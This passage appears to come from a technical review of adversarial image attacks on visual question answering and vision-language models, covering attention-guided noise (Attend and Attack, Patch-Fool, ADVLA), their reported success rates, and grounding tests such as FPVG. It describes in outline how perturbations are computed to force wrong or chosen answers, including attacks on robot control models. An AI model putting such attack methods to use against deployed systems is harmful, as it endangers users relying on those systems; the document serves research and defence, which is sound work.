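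Attention did not prevent these attacks, but the results don't show whether it made them harder. Testing that would require finding the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, which the VQA attack was not designed to do. The attack also had a loose limit on perturbation size. Carlini and Wagner could make an image classifier fail by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel's value, a difference of at most 1 on the same scale. Fukui and colleagues had already trained a suitable comparison model, a version of MCB without attention that reached 59.8% accuracy, compared with 62.5% with attention, but Xu and colleagues attacked only the version with attention.

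### What the heatmaps show

The evidence that attention moved consists of heatmaps for three photographs, before and after the attack. One photograph shows a stop sign and a street sign. Both models put most of their attention on the stop sign in the clean image and answered correctly. In the adversarial image, they put most of it on the street sign and identified the traffic sign as a one-way sign. Xu and colleagues suggest this happened because street signs and one-way signs are both long rectangular metal plates. In another photograph, the attention moved from rail tracks to windows.

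They write that the attacks drew attention away from the useful regions "in most cases", but they do not measure the shift. They could have reported how much attention weight left the evidence region, or how much the two maps overlapped, for all 100 photographs in the Gold set. Still, three examples are enough to show that noise computed only to change an answer can also move the attention.

The researchers concluded that adversarial examples can fool both the attention component and the classification component of a VQA model. The heatmaps are consistent with this, but they cannot show that the shift in attention helped change the answer. The shift may have helped through the weight path, if the street sign already looked enough like a one-way sign. Or the noise may have acted through the feature path, making the whole image suggest a one-way sign, and moved the map only as a side effect.

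One could separate these explanations by holding one path fixed. MCB is well suited to this because it uses its attention map only as a set of weights in a sum. Let $\alpha_i$ and $v_i$ be the weights and features from the clean image, and $\alpha_i^\ast$ and $v_i^\ast$ those from the adversarial image. The experimenter would compute two mixed sums,

$$\sum_i \alpha_i\, v_i^\ast \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_i \alpha_i^\ast\, v_i$$

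and pass each through the rest of the model. If the clean weights and adversarial features still produce the target answer, the attack did not need to move the attention. If the adversarial weights and clean features produce it, moving the attention was enough. If neither mixture does, the attack relied on both changes together.

This test applies only to existing noise. An attacker who could not move the attention might find different noise that works just as well, so the experimenter should also repeat the whole attack with the attention weights held at their clean values and the same distance limit. Stabilising the attention map would be a poor defence for this model if the attack still succeeded on all 100 Gold triples, but it would be worthwhile if the attack mostly failed.

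Both experiments need a baseline, because attention maps may shift under any noise of this size. Random noise or failed attacks would provide one, but Xu and colleagues made neither comparison. If attention moved just as far in failed attacks, the movement would be a poor explanation for the successful ones.

Because of N2NMN's design, when the layout for a question ends in "exist" or "count", an attack can succeed only by changing the attention map. A small change in the map's values could be enough, even if attention doesn't visibly move from one object to another. With a "describe" module, an attack can succeed with or without changing the map, as in MCB.

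### Answers of the wrong type

The attacks mostly failed when the target answer did not fit the question. Xu and colleagues attribute this to a language prior, a model's tendency to answer from the question and its training statistics regardless of the image. For example, it is hard to make a model answer "silver" to a "how many" question when it has learned that such questions take a number.

They first looked for this effect with the question "What sport is this?". They asked each model this about 5,000 unaltered photographs and counted the answers. Then they took one photograph and tried each possible answer as the target. They could raise every answer that a model had given at least once to a probability above 0.1, and answers that it had given more often tended to reach higher probabilities. MCB gave a wider range of answers than N2NMN, and many of MCB's answers had nothing to do with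 sport. The researchers took this as a sign that N2NMN has the stronger language prior, although they tested only one question.

A second experiment used deliberately unsuitable targets. It used 100 questions of five types, beginning with "What color", "What animal", "Is", "How many" or "Where". It gave each question a target that would suit one of the other types and tested every question on five photographs.

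| Unsuitable targets, 500 attempts per model | MCB | N2NMN |
|---|---|---|
| Attack by Xu and colleagues | 7.8% | 4.6% |
| Carlini-Wagner attack | 6.8% | 3.8% |

This is a large drop from the 100% success on the Gold set, and attention is an unlikely reason for it. The attacks used the same models and distance limit, so if selecting the right region had protected the answer, it should also have done so against plausible wrong answers. For example, an attacker could make the models call a green light red, but would rarely have gotten them to call it "seven".

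The resistance may come from how the models combine the question with the image. N2NMN's "describe" module multiplies the vector from the attended regions, number by number, with a vector computed from the question. Where the question vector has a value near zero, the corresponding image feature has almost no effect, however much the noise changes it. The question can therefore suppress features that would favour an answer of the wrong type. MCB combines the question and the image in a similar way after the attention step. This explanation fits the results, but Xu and colleagues did not test it, for example by changing the question while keeping the adversarial image.

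A model can have this kind of resistance without using the image well, or at all. A model that ignored the image and always gave the most common answer to a question would resist every attack on the image, but it would be useless for finding out what the image showed. For this reason, researchers have tried to train language priors out of VQA models, but a model with a weaker prior could be easier to push towards absurd answers.

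An attack can also change a model's answer without producing the target answer. In one example from the supplemental material, the question was why a man was wearing a head covering, and the target was a rare answer, "navy". On the clean images, the models gave answers such as "protection" and "safety". Neither model answered "navy" on any of the five attacked photographs, but nine of the ten answers changed, and seven became "yes". Such an attack still harms the user. Since "yes" is an unsuitable reply to a "why" question, the example also shows that the language prior does not reliably keep a model to answers that fit.

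The prior gives the least protection against the attacks that would be most useful to an attacker. Xu and colleagues give the example of a car that asks whether there is a stop sign ahead. An attacker who wants the car to stop needs the answer "yes", which suits the question and is common in the training data. A simple rule could reject "silver" as an answer to this question, but no rule based on the question alone can tell a true "yes" from a false one.

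### Conditions of the experiment

These were white-box attacks on digital images, like the attack on DenseCap, and neither VQA model had any defence. Some of the noise also fooled a model without access to it. Xu and colleagues made 100 adversarial images for MCB from the Gold set, and 79 of them also fooled N2NMN, while 60 of those made for N2NMN fooled MCB. Earlier research had found that targeted attacks on one image classifier almost never transferred to another.

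Both VQA models get their image features from the same pretrained network, ResNet-152, and the researchers attribute the high transfer rates to this. The result is therefore weak evidence about models with different image encoders. It suggests that much of the noise acts on the shared features, before either model computes its attention. The altered features could have changed the answer through the attention weights, the contents of the regions, or both.

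MCB dates from 2016 and N2NMN from 2017, and both choose from a fixed list of answers. Current vision-language models generate free text and compute attention in many layers, so the 100% success rate and the resistance to unsuitable answers may not carry over to them. Xu and colleagues' attack succeeded without targeting attention directly, but some newer attacks on current models do target it.

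## Using the model's own attention map to place the noise

Xu and colleagues allowed their noise to cover the whole image and computed it without the attention map. *Attend and Attack* (Sharma, Kalra and colleagues, 2018) used the map in the attack. Its idea follows from the argument that attention protects a model. If changes outside the attended regions hardly matter, an attacker who wants to add little noise should put it inside those regions.

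### A network trained to produce noise

The attack targets Show, Ask, Attend and Answer, a VQA model by Kazemi and Elqursh (2017) that applies soft attention to a 14 × 14 grid of image features. The attacker runs this model on an image and a question, then multiplies the features in each grid cell by that cell's attention weight. A second, smaller network turns the weighted grid into a 448 × 448 noise pattern, using four layers that enlarge it by factors of 2, 2, 2 and 4. The attacker then adds this noise to the image.

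Sharma and colleagues kept the VQA model's parameters fixed and trained only the second network, $g_\theta$, to minimise

$$\lVert N\rVert \;-\; \lambda\,\mathcal{L}\big(J(x+N,\,Q),\,y\big), \qquad N=g_\theta(x,Q)$$

where $N$ is the noise and $y$ the correct answer. The first term penalises large noise, and the second rewards noise that makes the correct answer improbable. Any wrong answer counts as a success. Xu and colleagues ran a new search for every image, but this network needs training only once and then produces noise for a new image in a single pass.

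The objective does not reward moving the attention map or keeping the noise in the attended regions. The noise can still gather in those regions because cells with low weights pass almost no information to the second network. Sharma and colleagues show this in one example, a photograph of flowers in a vase. The noise lies mainly where the model had attended, and the model's answer about the kind of flower changes from roses to sunflower.

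### Which answers changed

The attack reduced the model's accuracy from 61.1% to 33.4%. The best of the four baselines was the iterative fast gradient sign method, which repeatedly changes every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that increases the loss. The strongest attack in *Did the model understand the question?* changed only the question and reduced a VQA model's accuracy from the same 61.1% to 19%.

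| Accuracy by question type | No attack | Iterative gradient sign | Attend and Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 62.3% | 34.4% | 12.8% |
| Yes/no | 66.8% | 60.0% | 37.0% |
| Number | 31.7% | 24.3% | 30.9% |
| Other | 41.2% | 26.4% | 36.6% |
| All questions | 61.1% | 40.8% | 33.4% |

Attend and Attack did more damage than the baseline on colour and yes/no questions, and less on the other two types. On yes/no questions it pushed accuracy below the 50% expected from random guessing, so the noise must often have reversed the answer rather than only making the image harder to read. Colour and yes/no questions both have only a few common answers. A network trained on many images may learn reusable noise that turns "yes" into "no" or one colour into another, while rarer answers may need noise computed for the particular image.

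The overall figures are inconsistent with the figures by question type. For the single-step version of the gradient sign method, accuracy fell by 16.9 points on colour questions, by at most 6.2 on any other type, and by 13.2 overall. At least 65% of the questions would have to be about colour to produce that average. But with that many colour questions, Attend and Attack would have lowered overall accuracy by more than 32 points, and the reported drop is 27.7. The table therefore contains an error, though it probably doesn't explain the large differences between question types.

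Sharma and colleagues concluded that counting questions are much harder to attack. The attack removed 79% of the model's accuracy on colour questions but less than 3% on number questions. Accuracy on number questions started low and so had less room to fall, but that cannot explain the whole difference.

Language priors may explain more of the number questions' near-immunity to noise. Soft attention is poorly suited to counting because its weights sum to 1. Two identical dogs with half the weight each produce the same vector $\hat v$ as one dog with all the weight. The model may therefore get many of its correct counts by guessing common numbers, and image noise hardly affects such guesses. Giving the model blank images would test this. If it still answered about 30% of the number questions correctly, the near-immunity would be little evidence of robustness.

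The iterative baseline reduced accuracy on number questions by about a quarter, so at least one attack can impair counting. However, it used far more noise. Alternatively, the trained network may have hardly altered the images for number questions, since its objective penalises noise that doesn't change the answer. Sharma and colleagues do not report the amount of noise by question type.

### How small the noise was

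To reward attacks that use little noise, Sharma and colleagues proposed the effectiveness-to-noise ratio (ENR). It divides the relative loss of accuracy by the mean squared change per pixel and colour channel:

$$\text{ENR}=\frac{(\text{clean accuracy}-\text{attacked accuracy})\,/\,\text{clean accuracy}}{\operatorname{mean}\big[(x^\ast-x)^2\big]}=\frac{0.454}{0.0048}\approx 94.6$$

None of the baselines scored above 1. The ratio can overrate weak attacks because its numerator, the loss of accuracy, cannot exceed 1, while its denominator, the mean squared change, can be arbitrarily close to zero. An attack that removed 1% of the accuracy with a mean squared change of 0.00001 would score 1,000 despite being nearly useless. Comparing attacks by the accuracy they remove at the same noise level avoids this problem.

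The figure of 0.0048 also sounds smaller than it is. If it is a mean square on a scale from 0 to 1, as the definition states, the root-mean-square change is about 0.069, or 18 on the scale from 0 to 255, compared with an average of less than 10 for the images that Xu and colleagues made. Noise concentrated in part of the image must also be stronger there. If all of it lay in a quarter of the image, the root-mean-square change there would be about 35, which could well be visible.

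The figure may not be a mean square. Sharma and colleagues report noise of about 0.68 for the three gradient sign baselines, which is hardly possible as a mean square if pixel values run from 0 to 1. In an image with evenly spread brightness, changing every pixel to black or white, whichever is further from its original value, gives a mean square of only 0.58. They may have measured the average absolute change instead, or used pixel values on another scale. If 0.0048 is an average absolute change on the scale from 0 to 1, it equals only about 1.2 on the scale from 0 to 255.

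### An uneven comparison

On any of these readings, the baselines used much more noise than Attend and Attack and had less effect. The reported noise for the gradient sign methods was about 140 times as high. For the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest noise that works, it was about 0.2, some 40 times as high, and the attack reduced accuracy by only 12.1 points. But when Xu and colleagues used a version of this attack to make the model give a chosen wrong answer, which is harder, it succeeded every time on their Gold set.

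These results suggest that Sharma and colleagues did not tune the baselines well. For any image, a direct search over the pixels can in principle find the noise the trained network would produce, so a well-run search with the same objective should do at least as well as the network.

The comparison also cannot show whether the attention map helped, because Attend and Attack uses both the map and a trained network, while the baselines use neither. Sharma and colleagues report no version without the map. They could have isolated the map's effect by training the same network on unweighted image features, or on features weighted with the map from a different image.

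### Attention-guided noise against random placement

Later studies of other models include such controls. *Patch-Fool* (2022) attacks image-classification transformers by changing one of an image's 196 patches, without limiting the pixel values. It selects the patch that receives the most attention in an early layer. When the attack optimised only the classification loss, DeiT-B, a larger version of DeiT-small, kept 22.1% accuracy with this patch and 24.8% with a random one. For two smaller models, the difference was just over one percentage point. The choice among the first six layers mattered about as much, changing DeiT-B's accuracy by up to 2.9 points.

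*Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (Kwak, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative test on current vision-language models. Kwak and colleagues tried to make a model describe an image with a caption of their choosing. They computed the noise on three CLIP models and relied on it transferring to the model under attack. They used one attention map per image, from the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, to decide where to put the noise. The attack started with the most-attended regions and moved outwards in ten stages, changing no pixel by more than 16 out of 255. For comparison, they ran the same staged attack on random regions and on low-attention regions. In a separate test, they kept the noise on a single high-attention region throughout.

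| Where the attack put the noise | Success on Gemini-2.5-Flash | Success on Qwen3-VL-235B |
|---|---|---|
| High-attention regions, in stages | 51.8% | 64.8% |
| Random regions, in stages | 47.2% | 62.9% |
| Low-attention regions, in stages | 46.2% | 60.5% |
| One high-attention region throughout | 31% | not reported |

Attention-guided placement beat random placement by only 4.6 and 1.9 points, and with 1,000 images, the 1.9-point difference could easily be chance. The version that targeted low-attention regions kept about nine tenths of the attack's success, so changes in unattended regions probably do matter. This comparison may understate the effect of placement, because the attack covers more of the image at each stage and the three versions probably share many pixels by the end.

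Keeping the noise in one high-attention region worked much worse than spreading it over random regions. Kwak and colleagues attribute this to the remaining regions, which still support the original description. The limit on each pixel also restricts concentrated noise more, because the pixels in a small region soon reach it. Attend and Attack instead penalised the total noise, which lets noise be more concentrated, so its noise may still have been well placed.

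*A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (2026) also gives little support for concentrating noise. Allowing more noise on pixels with high saliency in a CLIP-based map made the attack less successful than uniform limits did on three of the four models it transferred to.

The evidence from robots is harder to interpret. *ADVLA* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) attacks OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. With pixel values changed by at most 2 out of 255, the robot failed 39.15% of its simulated tasks without the attention map and 47.35% when the attack multiplied the gradient by it. But the attack's formula then uses only the sign of the gradient, and multiplying by a positive weight does not change the sign, so the two versions should behave alike. The difference is too large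 to be chance over 2,000 trials, so the code probably does something that the formula leaves out.

Zhang and colleagues also confined the noise to the most-attended patches, which covered less than a tenth of the image. With the noise limited to 4 out of 255, the robot failed 91.4% of the time, about as often as with noise everywhere (90.7%). They did not test the same number of randomly chosen patches, so perhaps noise on any tenth of the image would have been enough.

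In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), a patch on the most-attended area made robots fail more often than the same kind of patch at a random position, on ten simulated tasks. However, a patch in that area may also hide the object the robot has to pick up. A plain grey patch in the same place would show how much of the effect comes from covering the object.

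*Attacking vqa systems via adversarial background noise* (Chaturvedi and Garain, 2020) shows that changing only background pixels can make VQA models give a particular wrong answer. On CLEVR, a dataset of computer-generated scenes with simple shapes, the attack succeeded every time against N2NMN and one other model when the target was the same type of answer as the original. For targets of another type, success dropped to 22.3% on N2NMN and 73.9% on the other model. The noise may work by drawing attention to the background, or by altering the features of nearby objects, as it could in DenseCap.

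### Whether distorted attention explains the wrong answers

Sharma and colleagues also claim that attacks which distort the attention map typically succeed in changing the answer. They support this with one image, for which the model was asked what is in the top right corner and originally answered "tree". Two of the five attacks left the answer unchanged. The other three distorted the map and changed the answer to "coca-cola", "chips" and "pole". As with the earlier heatmaps, the same noise may have changed both the map and the answer.

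In experiments by Kwak and colleagues, noise in random regions that did not overlap the most-attended area still reduced attention on that area. A drop in attention there is therefore weak evidence that an attack targeted the area.

In *Induced Attention Invariance* (2019), Sharma, Kalra and Morency, who had earlier worked on *Attend and Attack*, measured the shift by comparing attention maps before and after gradient sign attacks on three VQA models. After the attacks, the maps correlated less with the originals and spread their weight more evenly. The researchers did not compare successful attacks with failed ones, which would have tested the earlier claim directly.

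They did, however, try to stabilise the attention. To the usual training loss they added a penalty on the average of

$$\left\lVert\frac{\partial a}{\partial x}\right\rVert^2$$

where $a$ stands for the attention scores before the softmax and $x$ for the image. The penalty is small when slight changes to the image hardly affect the scores. Averaged over three gradient sign attacks, the relative loss of accuracy fell from 28.0% to 12.1% for Show, Ask, Attend and Answer, and by a little more than half for the other two models. Accuracy on clean images dropped by less than one point.

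This is better evidence for the weight path than any of the heatmaps, because the researchers intervened on the attention scores and the attacks became less effective. The evidence is still indirect because the scores depend on the image features, and the same training may have made those features less sensitive too. The penalty may also have weakened the gradients that these three attacks follow without eliminating noise that could fool the model. The researchers did not test the retrained models against Attend and Attack, which needs no gradient at attack time.

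## Testing what an answer depends on: the three-run grounding test

Sharma and colleagues measured how far their attacks moved the attention maps, but not whether the answers came to depend on different image regions. Researchers have tried to find out what an answer depends on by comparing attention maps with where people look, using gradients, and removing parts of the image and rerunning the model.

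### Where people look

Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016), in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, collected human attention maps for about 60,000 questions. They showed people a blurred image with a question and its answer, and asked them to sharpen just enough of the image for someone else to answer the question. In a pilot study, a second group answered from the partly sharpened images with 78.7% accuracy, compared with 80.0% on the original images. The sharpened regions therefore contained nearly all the information people needed to answer.

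The researchers divided each map into a 14 × 14 grid, ranked the cells by attention, and calculated the correlation between the human and model rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Compared with human maps | All maps | Without centre-focused maps |
|---|---|---|
| Stacked attention network | 0.249 | 0.038 |
| Hierarchical co-attention network | 0.264 | 0.114 |
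| Saliency model, which ignores the question | 0.497 | −0.063 |
| Another person | 0.623 | not reported |

The saliency model did best of the three because people often ask about things in the middle of a photograph. An artificial map that highlighted only the centre correlated with the human maps at 0.458, well above either VQA model. When Das and colleagues dropped the human maps that correlated positively with this central map, the VQA models agreed with people more than the saliency model did, but their agreement fell to almost nothing.

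A model can get a low correlation even if it used the right region, because the ranking covers all 196 cells, including those irrelevant to the question. A high correlation would show only that the map is plausible, since a model could attend to the right region and still answer from the question alone.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights faithfully explain a model's predictions. Their text models used a recurrent network to produce a vector for each word and soft attention to take a weighted sum of the vectors. They argued that faithful weights should agree with other measures of importance, and that replacing them with very different weights should change the prediction.

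Neither expectation held consistently. The rank correlation between attention and gradients was about 0.4 on sentences from film reviews and about 0.1 on newsgroup posts. Jain and Wallace then froze the word vectors and searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while barely changing the output, and they often found them. For one negative review, the model had put most of its weight on "waste", but it made the same prediction when they moved the weight to "was". An exception was recognising diabetes from hospital records, where a few words settle a positive diagnosis and moving the weight off them changed the output.

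Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the search for alternative weights because it set the weights separately for each text, without a trained model that produced them. They instead trained a complete second model to match the first one's predictions using different attention weights. This also worked, though the attention maps differed less from the first model's than those from the original search.

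They also tested whether the attention weights contained useful information by giving them to a simpler network that processed each word on its own. On the diabetes task, this network had an F1 score (where 1 is perfect) of 0.753 with the original model's weights, 0.503 with the second model's and 0.404 with equal weights. Trained attention had therefore picked out words that matter for the task in general. On two news tasks, the original model did almost as well with equal weights as with learned ones, so its attention could explain little there.

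Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) describes the debate as unlikely to end soon. Faithfulness is what matters for image attacks, and on that point the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since both found that a model can make the same predictions with quite different attention.

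How far this applies to images probably depends on how much a model mixes its inputs before it attends to them. When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with one that processed each word separately, the correlation between attention weights and gradients on the film reviews rose from about 0.4 to 0.7. Anderson and colleagues' UpDn model, which attends once to a set of detected boxes, is closer to this simpler design, although its box features contain some context. Current vision-language models mix their tokens in every layer, so their attention weights are harder to interpret.

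### Gradients and removal

Grad-CAM combines the features of each image region with the gradient of the answer's score. A region ranks high if slightly strengthening its features would raise the score. A large change, such as removing the region, may have a very different effect.

Leave-one-out measures that larger effect directly. The experimenter removes one object, runs the model again and records how far the original answer's score falls. This is repeated for every object, so an image with 91 detected objects needs 91 extra runs. The method can also miss important evidence when objects duplicate each other. If a detector has drawn three boxes around the same dog, removing any one of them may not change the score, and all three will look unimportant.

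Removing a whole group of objects avoids this problem. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined two such measures for text, and they work in the same way for images. Let $R$ be the parts of the input that an explanation identifies as important, and let $p(\cdot)$ be the probability of the model's original answer given some set of inputs:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(\text{all}) - p(\text{all without } R), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(\text{all}) - p(R)$$

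If an explanation is faithful, removing $R$ should substantially reduce support for the answer (a high comprehensiveness score), and keeping only $R$ should reduce it very little (a low sufficiency score).

DeYoung and colleagues found that attention can be plausible to people without being very faithful to what the model relies on. They compared attention weights with LIME, a method that perturbs the input many times and fits a simple model to the results. On film reviews, attention agreed better with the words people had marked (0.417 against 0.280 for LIME). But removing the words LIME ranked highest reduced the model's confidence more than removing those attention ranked highest, with a comprehensiveness of 0.187 against 0.129.

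### Three runs and four categories

Reich, Putze and Schultz combined the two removal tests into a single measure, Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding (FPVG). They did not ask an explanation method which objects were important. They took the relevant objects from human-readable annotations in GQA, a dataset of photographs with automatically generated questions. The model answers each question three times, with all detected objects, with only the relevant ones and with only the irrelevant ones. For question $j$, with answers $\hat a$,

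$$\text{FPVG}_j = \big(\hat a_j^{\,\text{all}} = \hat a_j^{\,\text{rel}}\big) \wedge \big(\hat a_j^{\,\text{all}} \neq \hat a_j^{\,\text{irrel}}\big)$$

The question is well grounded if both conditions hold. The first shows that the relevant objects were enough for the answer, and the second shows that the irrelevant ones were not. FPVG₊ is the share of questions that are well grounded.

A detected box counts as relevant if the area it shares with an annotated object is more than half the area the two cover together. It counts as irrelevant if it covers no more than a quarter of any relevant object. The main detector found 91 objects per image on average, of which 5 were relevant and 62 irrelevant. The other 24 or so partly covered a relevant object and appear only in the run with all objects.

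The formula does not use the correct answer, so an answer can be right or wrong whether it is well or badly grounded, which gives four categories. The five questions below are invented.

| Question (correct answer) | All | Relevant only | Irrelevant only | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What colour is the traffic light? (red) | red | red | green | well grounded, right |
| What animal is on the sofa? (cat) | dog | dog | pillow | well grounded, wrong |
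| Is the man wearing a hat? (yes) | yes | yes | yes | badly grounded, right |
| What is the boy holding? (bat) | bat | umbrella | bat | badly grounded, right |
| What is on the plate? (pizza) | cake | pizza | cake | badly grounded, wrong |

The model's accuracy is 60%, but its FPVG₊ is only 40%. In the second row, the model used the cat but mistook it for a dog, which is a recognition error rather than a grounding error. The answer about the hat never changes, so it may come from a language prior. The model probably inferred the bat from the surrounding baseball field. In the last row, the model gets the pizza right until the irrelevant objects are present, which is the kind of failure that attention was supposed to prevent.

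When Reich and colleagues left out the run with only irrelevant objects, UpDn's share of well-grounded questions on a smaller version of GQA rose from 17.5% to 77.6%. So for about 60% of the questions, UpDn gave the same answer whether it had all the objects, only the relevant ones or only the irrelevant ones.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can hide this when researchers average them separately. For many questions, UpDn had excellent sufficiency, with the probability falling by less than one percentage point, but poor comprehensiveness. A model that ignored the image would produce the same pattern. The two measures also track only the probability of a single answer. If that answer falls from 40% to 39.5% while another rises from 35% to 41%, sufficiency looks nearly perfect even though the model's answer has changed.

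FPVG has the opposite weakness. It counts a fall in probability from 99% to 55% as no change, because the answer still ranks first. Recording the probabilities as well would therefore be useful for small perturbations.

### When the methods disagree

To check that FPVG measures faithfulness, Reich and colleagues used three methods to rank the objects for each question by their importance to UpDn. For a question with $N$ relevant objects, they counted how many of them ranked in the top $N$.

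| Relevant objects among the top-ranked | Well-grounded questions | Badly grounded questions |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 60.9% | 26.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 10.4% | 8.5% |
| Leave-one-out | 29.8% | 16.0% |

All three methods found more of the relevant objects in the well-grounded questions, which supports FPVG's categories. Grad-CAM's support is weak because the gap was only 1.9 points. With about 5 relevant objects out of 91, a random ranking would match about 5% of the time, so the Grad-CAM ranking was not much better than chance. Leave-one-out provides less independent evidence than attention because it removes objects, as FPVG does.

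The differences between the rows are larger than those between the columns. On the same well-grounded questions, someone using attention would conclude that UpDn mostly relied on the right objects, while someone using Grad-CAM would conclude that it hardly did. One reason is that the methods measure different things. Attention measures an object's share in a weighted sum, Grad-CAM measures the effect of small changes to its features, and leave-one-out measures the effect of removing that object alone. Duplicate boxes could therefore explain part of the gap between attention and leave-one-out, because removing one box leaves its duplicates in place.

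Some methods may also be less faithful than others. *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) tested how faithful importance measures are for VQA. According to Reich and colleagues, attention and leave-one-out did best for UpDn on GQA, while the results cast doubt on Grad-CAM. Attention may therefore be a reasonable guide for this model, despite the results for text. But researchers usually judge faithfulness by removing inputs and checking whether the prediction changes, so this ranking depends on removal being a fair test.

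Researchers who study image perturbations should therefore choose their method before they see the results, and confirm any shift in a heatmap by removing or replacing the objects involved.

### Scores for different architectures

Reich and colleagues ran the test on a range of VQA models. The figures below cover the roughly 110,000 GQA questions for which the detector found both relevant and irrelevant objects.

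| Model | Design | Accuracy | FPVG₊ | Right but badly grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAC | several attention steps | 59.2% | 22.6% | 43.8% |
| UpDn | one attention step | 58.0% | 25.4% | 42.2% |
| MCAN | transformer | 65.8% | 26.4% | 45.6% |
| OSCAR+ | pretrained transformer | 70.0% | 26.4% | 49.6% |
| MMN | transformer with modules | 68.2% | 28.2% | 46.3% |
| DFOL | neural and symbolic | 57.5% | 30.2% | 37.3% |
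| VLR | symbolic | 57.4% | 36.2% | 32.8% |

The most accurate model, OSCAR+, was badly grounded on 71% of the questions it got right. When given only irrelevant objects, it still answered 50.2% of all questions correctly. The best-grounded model was VLR, an earlier design by the same researchers. It follows explicit rules to look up the answer in a list of detected objects and their properties.

These scores depend on the object detector as well as the architecture. OSCAR+ uses image features from a stronger detector than the other models in the table. When the researchers gave UpDn those features, its FPVG₊ rose from 25.4% to 33.2%, well above that of OSCAR+. But they warn against comparing scores across detectors, because this one found only 45 objects per image, so using it changed the test as well as the features.

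The scores also lack a chance baseline. On a yes/no question, a model that guessed at random in each run would count as well grounded a quarter of the time. It is therefore hard to tell from scores of 22% to 36% how much these models use the relevant objects unless one separates yes/no questions from open ones. Reich and Schultz (2024) separated them in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, using another version of GQA. UpDn's FPVG₊ was 30.9% on open questions and 24.3% overall, so its score on the remaining questions must have been below 24.3%.

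### Grounding and unfamiliar answers

Researchers often use out-of-distribution tests, which change how common each answer is, to check whether a VQA model has learned more than language priors. If most bananas in the training questions are yellow, for example, the test has more green ones. On one such test, UpDn's accuracy fell from 51.4% to 30.8%.

UpDn's ratio of right to wrong answers fell more on badly grounded questions (from 1.11 to 0.43, or 61%) than on well-grounded ones (from 1.35 to 0.77, or 43%). MMN showed the same pattern, and VLR hardly changed in either group. Reich and colleagues concluded that good grounding matters more when a model can't rely on familiar answers.

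This result is partly built into the test. The badly grounded group includes the questions that a model answers the same way whatever objects it receives. Many of those answers must come from priors, and the new answer frequencies are meant to make priors fail. Well-grounded questions may also be easier, for instance because they are about larger objects.

Ying and colleagues, however, found that related measures, such as accuracy on the important objects alone, predicted a model's out-of-distribution accuracy no better than its ordinary accuracy did. The two findings are compatible because Reich and colleagues compared questions within a model, whereas Ying and colleagues compared models. For instance, MMN was more accurate than UpDn on the out-of-distribution test, although its FPVG₊ was slightly lower. Grounding may therefore help to show which answers are fragile without showing which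 model is the most robust.

Reich and Schultz argue that the tests are part of the problem. On one out-of-distribution test, two thirds of UpDn's correct answers were badly grounded, so a model could do fairly well without using the relevant objects. They built a stricter test by editing the descriptions of objects. If the answer to a question was "cat", they changed the cat's description to that of a dog or a bird and asked the question again. UpDn answered 40.1% of the questions correctly before the edits but only 16.3% after them, while VLR answered 81.2% correctly after them. After the edits, both models gave correct but badly grounded answers to only about 4% of the questions, though this was still nearly a quarter of UpDn's correct answers.

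The edits changed the object descriptions these models receive, not the pixels, but they show why a robustness test should not count every unchanged answer as a success.

### Limits of the test

FPVG depends on complete annotations. Reich and colleagues give the example of a question about the colour of a footballer's shirt, where the annotation points to one player. His teammates wear the same shirt, so the answer stays the same when he is removed, and the test wrongly reports bad grounding. Some of the "right but badly grounded" answers may therefore rest on good evidence.

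Removing objects also produces inputs unlike those in training. The run with only relevant objects keeps about 5 of 91, so the answer could change because so many objects are missing. UpDn seems to tolerate this, since its accuracy was 58.0% with all objects and 58.5% with only the relevant ones. MMN's accuracy fell from 68.2% to 64.4%, so its grounding score may be too low. The removal method also matters. Ying and colleagues compared several replacements for an object's features, including zeros, and chose a vector filled with −1 because it worked best in training.

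The measure was designed for models that receive a list of objects and choose one answer. Reich and colleagues say it could work for any model whose inputs divide into relevant and irrelevant parts, and Reich and Schultz used a version that defines relevance with the human attention maps from 2016. In a vision-language model, the experimenter could remove the object's image tokens, but the encoder has already mixed information between tokens, so the remaining ones may still contain traces of the object. Covering the object in the image before encoding avoids this but leaves a conspicuous blank area. Since these models write free text, the experimenter also needs a rule for when two answers count as the same.

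### Running the test before and after a perturbation

The published FPVG scores are for images without adversarial noise, so they do not show whether an attack changes what an answer depends on. Applying the three-run test to each clean image and again to its perturbed version could show this. The test on the perturbed image should at first reuse the boxes from the clean image. If the detector draws new boxes and the noise makes it miss every relevant object, FPVG skips the question. The average score could then improve because the attack's most damaging cases were left out.

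Suppose a model correctly calls a traffic light red, and an attack changes its answer to green. The three runs on the attacked image could give these results.

| All | Relevant only | Irrelevant only | Likely reading | FPVG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| green | red | green | the irrelevant objects caused the error | bad |
| green | green | red | the noise changed the light's own features | good |
| green | green | green | either set of objects is enough for the error | bad |

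Localisation could have prevented the error in the first row but not the one in the second, where the model relies on the right object but the attack has corrupted it. FPVG may therefore stay high while accuracy collapses, as could happen under an attack like the one on DenseCap, which changed the captions but left the boxes in place.

Swapping objects' features between the clean and attacked images would be more precise than removing objects. The experimenter could combine the light's clean features with the attacked features of everything else, then do the reverse. Because no object would be missing, the inputs would be closer to what the model normally receives. If the answer turned green with the clean light and attacked surroundings, the surroundings alone would be enough to cause the error. They might cause it through their own features or by drawing attention away from the light. Holding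 the attention weights at their clean values, as in the experiment suggested for MCB, would separate these two possibilities. Random noise would again serve as a baseline.

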